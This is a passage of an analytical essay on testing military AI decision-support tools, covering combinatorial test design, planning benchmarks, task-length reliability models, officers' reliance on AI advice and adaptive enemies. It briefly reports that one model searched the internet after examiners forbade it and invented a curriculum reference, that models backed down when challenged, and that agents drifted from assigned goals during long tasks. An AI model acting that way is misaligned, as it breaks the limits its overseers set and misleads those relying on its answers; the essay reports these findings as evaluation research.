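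The quality of the resulting plans is less clear. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way. The laboratory's lead for MASH reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, but the developers sat behind the operators and revised the tools in response to their comments. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those operators and scenarios, and a trial with new operators and new scenarios would be a stronger test.

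### Counting the combinations

If ten conditions affect a strike and each has two settings, such as clear or cloudy, or jammed or not jammed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The real number is much larger. DefenseScoop reports that a battle manager weighs dozens of variables when choosing a weapon, and 30 conditions with two settings each would give more than a billion combinations.

If five of the ten conditions concern aircraft and the other five concern space and cyber operations, testing each group separately takes only 32 + 32 = 64 tests. But 25 of the 45 possible pairs of conditions include one from each group. Separate tests would miss a problem caused by any of those 25 pairs, even though they covered every combination within each group.

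A common shortcut is to make sure that every pair of conditions appears in all four of its settings (both off, both on, and either one on alone). Ten conditions then need only six tests:

- In the first test, all ten conditions are off.
- Each condition is on in exactly three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each condition. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five.

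If each condition is on in a different set of three of the five tests, any two conditions are on together at least once, because two sets of three tests out of five must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because the sets differ. Using the infrared weapon in cloudy weather combines two conditions, so tests that cover every pair would include it.

Pair tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose a missile can find the launcher with a camera, satellite navigation or a data link from a drone. Cloud blinds the camera, jamming blocks the navigation signal, and a cyberattack cuts the link. Any two of these leave one method working, so the missile misses only when all three happen, as they do in 128 of the 1,024 combinations. Ten conditions form 120 possible trios, and the six tests never switch on all three conditions in 30 of them.

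Twenty problems with random settings, about as many as in DASH 2, would do better. Each trio has eight possible settings, and on average about 66 of the 960 in total would still never appear.

Software makes it more practical to test every combination. A tool that needs ten seconds per problem could work through all 1,024 in under three hours, though an expert who spent five minutes judging each plan would need about 85 hours. Engineers can also skip combinations that physics shows to be harmless, such as cloud and a weapon that doesn't need a clear view. Even so, exhaustive testing isn't feasible with 30 conditions. Skipping a combination just because it is rare is risky, since an enemy who discovers that it defeats the tool will try to create it.

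### A setting that did nothing

A test can list a condition without varying it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the authors' own benchmark for courses of action, COA-Bench. The benchmark has 50 invented scenarios based on five templates, including multi-domain combat, attacks on air defences and humanitarian evacuation. One setting was supposed to change how a scenario was framed, for instance to favour the Blue side. The software stored the setting but never used it, so a test of its effect showed exactly zero change.

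A less careful team might have reported that framing did not affect the plans. After the repair, the setting changed the result by 0.066. In a test with ten two-option conditions, one broken setting would reduce the 1,024 combinations to 512 different ones, but the list of completed tests would still show all 1,024.

COA-Bench also shows the effect of giving the enemy more choice. Blue won 92% of simplified battles against a single enemy plan, but 82% when the enemy drew eight plans and used the one with the highest score. Testing a plan against one response can therefore make it look better than it is. Each plan's score is 0.5*e* − 0.3*c* − 0.2*r*, where *e* is effectiveness, *c* is cost and *r* is risk.

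Vidra and colleagues say that 50 scenarios built from templates can't represent the complexity of real planning, and that their benchmark may give high scores to plans that experts would reject. They tested only simple programs that sampled plans at random, and no language models. The 92% and 82% figures therefore don't show how well current AI would plan an operation.

### Task length in different fields

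AI researchers also use "domain" for a field of work, such as programming or mathematics, and performance varies greatly between fields. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compares performance by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for the best models in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. For operating a computer through its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's model of success is:

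P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon in that field, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR assumes a β of about 0.6 when it has only overall scores. A model with a two-hour horizon in programming completes a two-hour programming task 50% of the time. If its horizon in another field is 50 times shorter, or 2.4 minutes, it completes a two-hour task in that field about 3% of the time.

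These figures are rough because METR had detailed scores for only some of the tests, and few tests of computer use. Inaccurate mouse clicks reportedly caused 75% of failures on one of those computer-use tests, which suggests that better tools could close much of the gap without better reasoning. Horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind those for programming but growing about as fast. Progress was slower in self-driving cars, where performance doubled about every 20 months.

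Models have improved greatly since that study, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. The test covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR still relies on the 2025 study for other fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

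METR's fields do not include military planning, but the gap between reading text and operating a screen matters for multi-domain tools. The winning company in DASH 3 had converted all the information into a form suited to its software. A tool that must read the same information off another service's map display may do much worse until someone builds a direct data connection.

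## From tactical tasks to strategic command

An instructor can check whether the weapon chosen by the weapon-matching tool could have destroyed the target, however many domains the tool covers. Decisions at higher levels are harder to check. A theatre commander who fires long-range missiles at launchers this week may not learn whether that was wise until the landing begins, and by then the weather and the enemy's moves will also have affected the result. A president who widens a war may wait years to see the outcome and has few similar cases to learn from. The president's advisers may also disagree about the goal. If one wants the enemy's army destroyed and another wants a ceasefire before winter, they could reach opposite judgments of the same plan.

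Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, so a reliability score makes sense for it, but predicting what an enemy commander intends is a mystery. The outcome of a war isn't a clear measure of how good a plan was either because, as Pfaff points out, a plan that failed may still have been the best available.

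The outcome of one campaign is weak evidence of a planner's skill. Suppose one planner always picks plans with a 60% chance of success, and another always picks plans with a 40% chance. If each fights one campaign, the better planner succeeds and the worse one fails only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The reverse happens 16% of the time, and otherwise they get the same result. An analyst would need about 95 campaigns from each planner to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. No country fights that many comparable campaigns, whereas the DASH 2 tools could produce 95 weapon pairings in under 20 minutes.

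### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to explain the difference between levels of command. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognising an object in an image as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper, and when a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as they want more butter when bread is cheap. Cheaper prediction therefore increases the demand for good data and clear judgment. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

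They sort military tasks by these two requirements.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon hits the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

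The four parts of a decision to strike one launcher look very different from those of a decision to widen the war by attacking launchers on the enemy's home territory.

| Part | Striking one launcher | Widening the war |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Many images of vehicles, though the enemy may use decoys | A few past wars, fought by other leaders with other weapons |
| Prediction | How likely is it that this vehicle is a launcher? | How likely is it that the strikes will end the war and not bring in another country? |
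| Judgment | How bad is hitting a civilian truck, compared with the benefit of destroying a launcher? Commanders can settle this in advance. | How much risk of a wider war is peace worth? Leaders and allies disagree and may change their minds. |
| Action | Fire or hold fire, then inspect the damage | Order the strikes, then live with effects that unfold over months |

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *b* the benefit of destroying a launcher and *c* the harm of hitting a civilian truck. If holding fire counts as zero, a strike is worthwhile when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means:

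*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The machine estimates the probability *p*, and people judge the benefit *b* and the harm *c*. A commander who considers the harm 19 times as large as the benefit should require a probability above 95% (19/20). The commander can set that threshold once and apply it to thousands of vehicles, which is why Goldfarb and Lindsay expect clear judgment to make automation possible. But the tool's estimate may be wrong if the enemy has disguised its launchers as trucks, or trucks as launchers, and then even the right threshold can lead to the wrong decision.

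The same formula applies to the decision to widen the war, with *p* as the probability that the strikes end it. Suppose the forecast is 75%. A minister who thinks a wider war would be twice as bad as peace would be good needs a forecast of at least 67%, and votes for the strikes. Another who thinks it would be nine times as bad needs 90%, and votes against. Raising the forecast to 80% would change neither vote. A forecast of 95% would persuade both, so prediction still matters, but nobody could establish that such forecasts are reliable. It would take about 70 comparable cases to check, to within ten percentage points, that events forecast at 75% happen 75% of the time.

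Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an enemy facing a force with good AI has a strong incentive to change the problem. The enemy can use decoys to mislead the AI's predictions, or disinformation to divide the allies whose judgment directs the AI.

Their two requirements don't correspond exactly to the levels of war. Missile defence, for example, has a clear aim but almost no wartime data. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use, and that the enemy could change its warheads and decoys on the day of an attack. Programmers often repaired military software in the field, sometimes travelling to ships by helicopter, but a missile war would be over too soon for that. Lindsay's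 later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* applies these objections to modern AI, which has succeeded mostly in commerce, where data are plentiful, tasks repeat and courts enforce the rules.

Prediction and judgment may not be sharply separate, because a machine with enough records of a commander's choices could predict the next one. This might work for a choice that officers make hundreds of times, such as how much risk to accept when striking near a road, but it would work badly for a decision that a president makes once. Language models can also generate aims and arguments for them, so the remaining case for human judgment is partly about authority. A country may want its elected leaders to decide what a war is for, even if a machine could suggest better aims.

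### The operational level

Much military planning falls between these two examples. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines operational tasks such as organising supplies, coordinating units and generating targets for artillery. As with combat models, outcomes that depend on what people will do are the hardest to predict. Even weather, which scientists measure constantly and understand fairly well, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead.

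The report finds that many products mix operational and strategic tasks, and warns against moving a tool from one level to another. A language model that summarises reports may be safe with a trained intelligence officer, who can spot omissions and inventions. A senior commander may not know the details well enough to notice them. If, for example, 5% of summaries contain a serious error and the intelligence officer catches 80% of those errors, 1% of summaries would mislead the officer. If the commander catches only 20%, 4% would mislead the commander, even though the software's error rate is the same.

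AI can still be very useful at this level. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that it could help with nearly any repeated decision process that uses large amounts of varied data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large reduction in staff, but it concerns the speed and accuracy of targeting, not whether the corps would choose the right targets for a campaign.

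### "Incredible combatants, but limited strategists"

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept a role for machines wherever the data and the aims allow it. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, separates tactics from strategy more firmly in his book *I, Warbot* (2021). In her War on the Rocks review, *Warbots*, Emma Salisbury concludes from the book that militaries should consider AI for tactics but not for strategy. A machine can search for the best move once someone has specified the rules and what counts as winning. Strategy may require changing the rules or deciding that a different goal is worth pursuing. Salisbury calls this transformational creativity, a term from Margaret Boden, and says it is entirely beyond AI. Strategists also have to weigh ethics, emotion and the unpredictability of other people.

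Some of these reasons are out of date. Salisbury wrote that AI could never adapt to tasks other than the one it was built for, and that a chess program would be useless at Go. General-purpose language models now do many tasks with the same training. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored highest on WARBENCH's tactical scenarios and also did well on a strategy exam at the US Army War College.

Payne's own later research also complicates the claim. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by newer models in simulated nuclear crises. It also describes an earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when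 doing so badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. These choices are strategic in that each depends on what the opponent may do. But the rules set the value of every outcome, so the models didn't have to choose their own aims.

Brenner (2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*. He expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but says nobody can rely on it for judgment or expect it to eliminate strategic surprise. One reason is that the necessary data are often missing or corrupted, sometimes because an enemy has planted false information.

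Nobody has a good measure of success at strategy, for either machines or people, which weakens both the claim that AI can do strategy and the flat claim that it can't. Salisbury's review describes a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed in 1979 to warn of an American nuclear attack. The model used more than 40,000 measures, but because no attack came, nobody could find out how often it would have detected one.

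### The War College examination

The Army War College educates senior officers, some of whom will become generals. After their core courses, students take an oral examination in which faculty choose three questions from a list of 12. The student answers each for about five minutes and then takes questions for ten minutes. Examiners grade students on their use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, and students need at least a B in all three.

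*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes MilBench, a project in which three faculty panels gave this examination to four commercial AI models in February and March 2026. The panels spoke to the models aloud, asked two or three questions from the official list and improvised the rest. The models received no course materials. None of the eight examiners failed any model.

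| Model | Mean grade on a 4.33-point scale | Equivalent | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 3.33 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 2.67 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 3.00 |

ChatGPT's lowest score was a B−, below the pass mark that students must reach in every category. Boyce and colleagues counted the model as passing because its combined grades were high enough, a slightly more lenient standard than the one for students.

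The human baseline is the examiners' memory of past students. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students. One called a model's performance among the best in five years, while another said a model barely passed. All the examiners knew they were questioning AI, which could have made them stricter or more generous. Some sessions lasted 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for a student. A fairer comparison would have the same examiners grade unlabelled transcripts from students and models.

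The follow-up questions revealed problems that a written test might have missed. Gemini's performance dropped sharply by the second question in every round, and its answers were repetitive by the third. ChatGPT searched the internet after the examiners had forbidden it and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. All four models tended to back down when challenged, and Claude immediately agreed when an examiner challenged it about a planning error. Backing down is right when the criticism is valid, so a commander would want to know how often a model abandons a correct answer, which MilBench did not count.

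### From examination to command

Passing the examination is good evidence that a model can explain and apply strategic ideas in conversation, which was far from certain a few years ago. It is much weaker evidence that the model would command well. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the examination tests students' grasp of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with serious consequences.

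The college doesn't need the examination to test everything, because it knows much more about its students. They have served for decades, and the examination counts for less than 10% of the final grade. A colonel who explains a campaign well has probably also led people under pressure, whereas a model can give the same explanation without that experience. The grade may therefore be a proxy, like language skill in Pearl and Bareinboim's example, and a colonel and a model with equal grades may have very different abilities.

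Researchers could test whether the examination predicts how well officers command by comparing their grades with their later performance, but MilBench did not attempt this. Even if grades strongly predicted officers' performance, they might not predict an AI's. A model's performance in a long exercise with incomplete information would be more relevant than its grade.

Boyce and colleagues cite wargame research by Wilcox and Metcalf, who concluded that commercial AI fails at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. In one exercise at the college, an AI system did not prompt planners to think about Taiwan, a critical factor that was absent from the scenario data. A good staff officer should notice such a gap. But people also overlook things their briefings leave out, and Boyce and colleagues don't report how often human planners made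 the same mistake.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

Wargames allow a more direct comparison, because people and models can face the same choices. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compares the choices of 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete. In the wargame, players advised the US president during a crisis in which a US aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to plan a response.

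The players had 21 possible actions across the two moves. For 16 of them, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is a loose standard with samples of this size. On an action that half the teams chose, the rates for 48 human teams and 80 simulated games could differ by up to about 18 percentage points without reaching significance.

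The designers made sure that the game had no best action, so the comparison measures only how closely a model's choices resemble those of experts. It does not show that GPT-3.5 was the best strategist, because a model that differs from the experts may be choosing worse or better.

The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire, but no more likely to fire. Applying the priorities requires difficult judgment because they can conflict. Shooting first may protect a ship but worsen the crisis, and the ranking doesn't specify how much risk of war is acceptable to save one ship.

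The models were also poor at imitating groups of people. Lamparth and colleagues asked each model to simulate a discussion within a team, and the simulated players rarely disagreed. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the actions they chose. Models like these would have been unreliable substitutes for human players, even where their average choices were similar to those of humans.

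*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which language models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models escalated at first. Unless people play the same game, it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the choices the game offers.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests eight newer models in a simulated dispute over Greenland and compares their actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Unlike wargame players, those governments faced real consequences. But their disputes and options differed from those in the simulation, so a gap between their behaviour and a model's may reflect the situation more than the decision-maker.

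MilBench compared models with people more recently than Lamparth and colleagues' wargame did, and the models did well. Comparing the two results can't show whether models have become better at handling crises, because MilBench graded spoken answers while the wargame recorded choices. Rerunning the 2024 wargame with current models would at least show whether their choices have moved closer to those of the 48 expert teams.

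### How far officers rely on AI

A decision-support system affects a war only through the people who accept or reject its advice. Let *a* be the share of its recommendations that are correct. Let *u* be the share of correct recommendations after which the staff make a good decision, and *v* the share of wrong ones after which they do. The overall share of good decisions is:

*au* + (1 − *a*)*v*

In this invented example, the same tool is right 90% of the time for three different groups.

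| Group | *u* | *v* | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew that can check the advice | 0.98 | 0.80 | 96% |
| A staff that accept nearly everything | 0.98 | 0.10 | 89% |
| A staff that distrust the tool | 0.60 | 0.80 | 62% |

A good score for the software therefore doesn't determine how much people will rely on it. Kahn and colleagues measured this reliance in a tactical task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. An AI system or a human analyst usually then gave advice, and the cadet could change the answer.

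Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap.

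They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1%. This probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

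Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions. That is sensible if the testing is relevant. But an officer who hears that a tool passed its tests, and isn't told that they covered only tactical tasks, may rely on it too much for strategic advice.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers' attitudes towards military AI depended on both the level of war and who oversaw the AI. He surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and randomly varied whether the AI in the scenario made tactical or strategic decisions, and whether people or machines oversaw it. Trust in strategic AI was 18.8% lower under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight than in a comparison group whose scenario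 specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Officers gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, although they supported it more than they trusted it.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a second experiment, from October 2023, on which features of AI increase officers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more when it operated under international regulation. Lushenko argues that these attitudes are "likely scalable" from tactics to strategy, but the experiment could not test this because its scenarios did not vary the level of decision. Both results could be right if precision increases trust at every level but officers start with less trust in strategic AI.

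Neither survey measured what officers do when they receive strategic advice. An officer who distrusts a tool may still follow its advice because a superior has ordered its use or there is no time to check. The cadets could check the AI's answer against the wings and tail they saw, but a staff deciding whether to widen a war has nothing so easy to check. Researchers would need to measure *u* and *v* again for strategic questions that have a right answer, and there is no equivalent of either figure for questions without one.

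Reliance can also change as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more over-reliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a new version of the tool is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, but the first crew in the table become less watchful. If they catch only 30% of its errors instead of 80%, the share of good decisions falls from 96.2% to 94.6%.

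## From short trials to long campaigns

Suppose the weapon-matching tool gives sound advice 97% of the time in a short trial, and a campaign requires 100 recommendations. If failures are independent, the chance that all 100 recommendations are sound is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If instead the tool always fails in 3% of theatres, for example where the enemy uses a type of launcher missing from its data, and never fails elsewhere, the chance is 97%. If half of the failures are of each kind, the chance is about 21%.

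In all three cases, a trial that takes one problem from each of many theatres would produce a score of about 97%, and the expected number of failures is three per 100 recommendations. If failures are independent, nearly every campaign has a few, but if they depend on the theatre, the tool is wrong every time in three campaigns out of 100 and never wrong in the rest.

Testers can distinguish these cases by going back to the theatres where the tool failed. Suppose it failed in 30 theatres out of 1,000, and they set one new problem in each of the 30. If the failures are independent, the tool will probably get about one of the new problems wrong, but if they depend on the theatre, it will get all 30 wrong. Testing another 1,000 problems, each from a new theatre, would only confirm the 97% success rate.

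### Recovering from errors

The 5% is the chance of a perfect record, which few campaigns need. If a force can absorb up to five bad recommendations, its chance of staying within that limit is 92% if failures are independent and 97% if they depend on the theatre. Clustering therefore matters most when a single failure could ruin the campaign, such as a strike on a hospital, and less when the force can correct the failure, such as by striking a missed launcher again the next day.

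Staff may also catch a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through 100 recommendations without an uncorrected error depends heavily on how many errors staff catch.

| Share of errors the staff catch | Chance of no uncorrected error in 100 recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% |

Running the tool again takes little effort, but it fixes only some errors. If failures are independent and the staff can recognise a bad answer, one retry cuts the failure rate from 3% to 0.09% and raises the chance of a campaign with no uncorrected failures to 91%. But if the tool failed because it lacks data on the enemy's launchers, for example, it will probably fail again.

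### Ord's half-life model

The best public data on how AI performance changes with the length of a task come from METR's software tests. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of them. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute a human would need to do the task. Success then declines like radioactive decay, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If *h* is the half-life and *t* the length of the task:

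P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

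Under Ord's model, the time horizon for 99% success is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. The model also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a somewhat larger gap, with the 80% horizon a sixth to a quarter as long.

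A constant hazard rate didn't fit human performance well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce a similar pattern.

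In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, *k*:

P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. When *k* is below 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 16-hour half-life, changing *k* from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of completing a 160-hour task from 0.1% to about 6%, but cuts the 99% horizon (the length of task it can complete 99% of the time) from 14 minutes to less than one. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right, so the horizons for 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain".

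### What repeated runs reveal

The hazard rate may only appear to fall because the tasks differ in difficulty, while the rate for each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The average failure rate in the first hour is about 26%. After five hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of those it is still working on are easy, and the average rate is below 3%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

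Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the hazard rate changes within a task, however precisely testers measure the curve. The curves that Ord and Hamilton studied are compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises. Testers can get the missing information by running the same task repeatedly. The chance of succeeding in two runs of a task is the square of the chance of succeeding in one if all tasks of a given length are equally hard, but the two chances are equal if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others.

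The software data lie between these extremes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and a task's length determined its difficulty. Similarly, METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore hard to tell from an overall success rate of 50% whether trying again will help.

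Zhao applied the method to METR's data and found no clear evidence, for any model, that the hazard rate falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results pointed towards a rising rate. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising rate.

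Zhao's interpretation also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. But long tasks may be difficult in different ways, so that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs to complete them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths. Military testers could run one simulated campaign for a day, a week and a month, several times each.

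None of these curves reaches the length of a real campaign. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. They see no reason why tasks longer than about 30 hours, the current maximum, should follow the same pattern.

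A campaign may also be many short tasks rather than one long one. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. Many pairings of weapons with targets are like this while missiles are plentiful. When stocks run low, each pairing limits the next, and a month of pairings becomes more like one long task.

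### Mistakes that stay in the record

One failure can also cause another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a very simple task that could go on indefinitely. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it read one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

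All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models became less accurate on each turn as the task went on, whereas people usually improve with practice.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of the models' earlier answers. When they made every past answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the record did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more wrong answers, and larger models were just as prone to this.

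Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. They could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Since newer models generally reason this way, earlier mistakes probably now have little effect on simple arithmetic. The effect may be stronger when an agent can't check its record the way it can redo a sum, for example when the record describes a stretch of sea as it was three weeks ago.

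The ship-tracking agent that Richard and colleagues imagine stores its guesses alongside real sightings, so its errors can build up. Suppose it starts with 100 confirmed entries and adds five guesses a day, one of them wrong, and nobody removes any. After a day, about 1% of its entries are wrong. After 30 days, 12% are wrong, although the agent guesses as accurately as it did at the start. A one-day trial would measure the accuracy of the guesses correctly but give a misleading picture of the log that officers would use a month later.

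Clearing out old guesses would help, but it would also discard some useful information. Detecting the problem is harder. Richard and colleagues report that established monitoring methods mostly track changes in the data entering a system and are less developed for changes in an agent's behavior. They also cite experiments in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure.

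### Crews over several weeks

How well a crew checks a tool's advice can also change during a campaign. In the earlier example, the crew that could check a 90% accurate tool made bad decisions 3.8% of the time. If tiredness or growing trust reduces the share of the tool's errors that the crew catches from 80% to 30% by the fourth week, that figure rises to 8.8%, even though the tool's accuracy hasn't changed.

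Rest helps a tired crew, but a rested crew may still stop checking a tool that has been right for three weeks. A crew can also lose too much trust, for instance by rejecting correct advice after one serious mistake. According to an article in War on the Rocks, operators in the field bypass systems they do not trust, and well-worded recommendations with precise coordinates encourage others to defer too much.

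The same article reports that intelligence officials want to use the Maven Smart System to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work, as in the 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell, each would have 72 seconds per decision throughout the shift. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment had less time, but they only had to recognise an aircraft by its shape. To learn how checking changes over a campaign, testers could plant known errors in the tool's advice on the first day and again in the third week, and count how many the crew catch each time.

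### Enemies who adapt

When a weapon works, the enemy changes its behaviour in response. In Ukraine, GPS-guided shells became less accurate as Russian forces jammed the satellite signals. Testers on a range without jamming would have kept measuring the original accuracy, however many shells they fired. Jamming also makes failures less independent, because it can affect every shell that needs the same signal.

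Software has the same weakness if many units use one version of it. Suppose the weapon-matching tool gives sound advice 97% of the time until the enemy finds a decoy that halves its success rate. If the enemy needs ten days to find each new trick and the engineers then need five days to fix the problem, the tool's success rate is 97% for two-thirds of the campaign and 48.5% for the other third, which averages about 81%. If the engineers needed only one day, the average would be about 93%.

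The average therefore depends on how quickly each side learns, which a trial without an opponent can't measure. How quickly engineers can revise the AI is easier to estimate, since the X-62A team could change an AI agent and fly it again within hours. But that team knew what had gone wrong, whereas a force in combat may take days to notice that it has been hitting decoys.

### Crises that run for many turns

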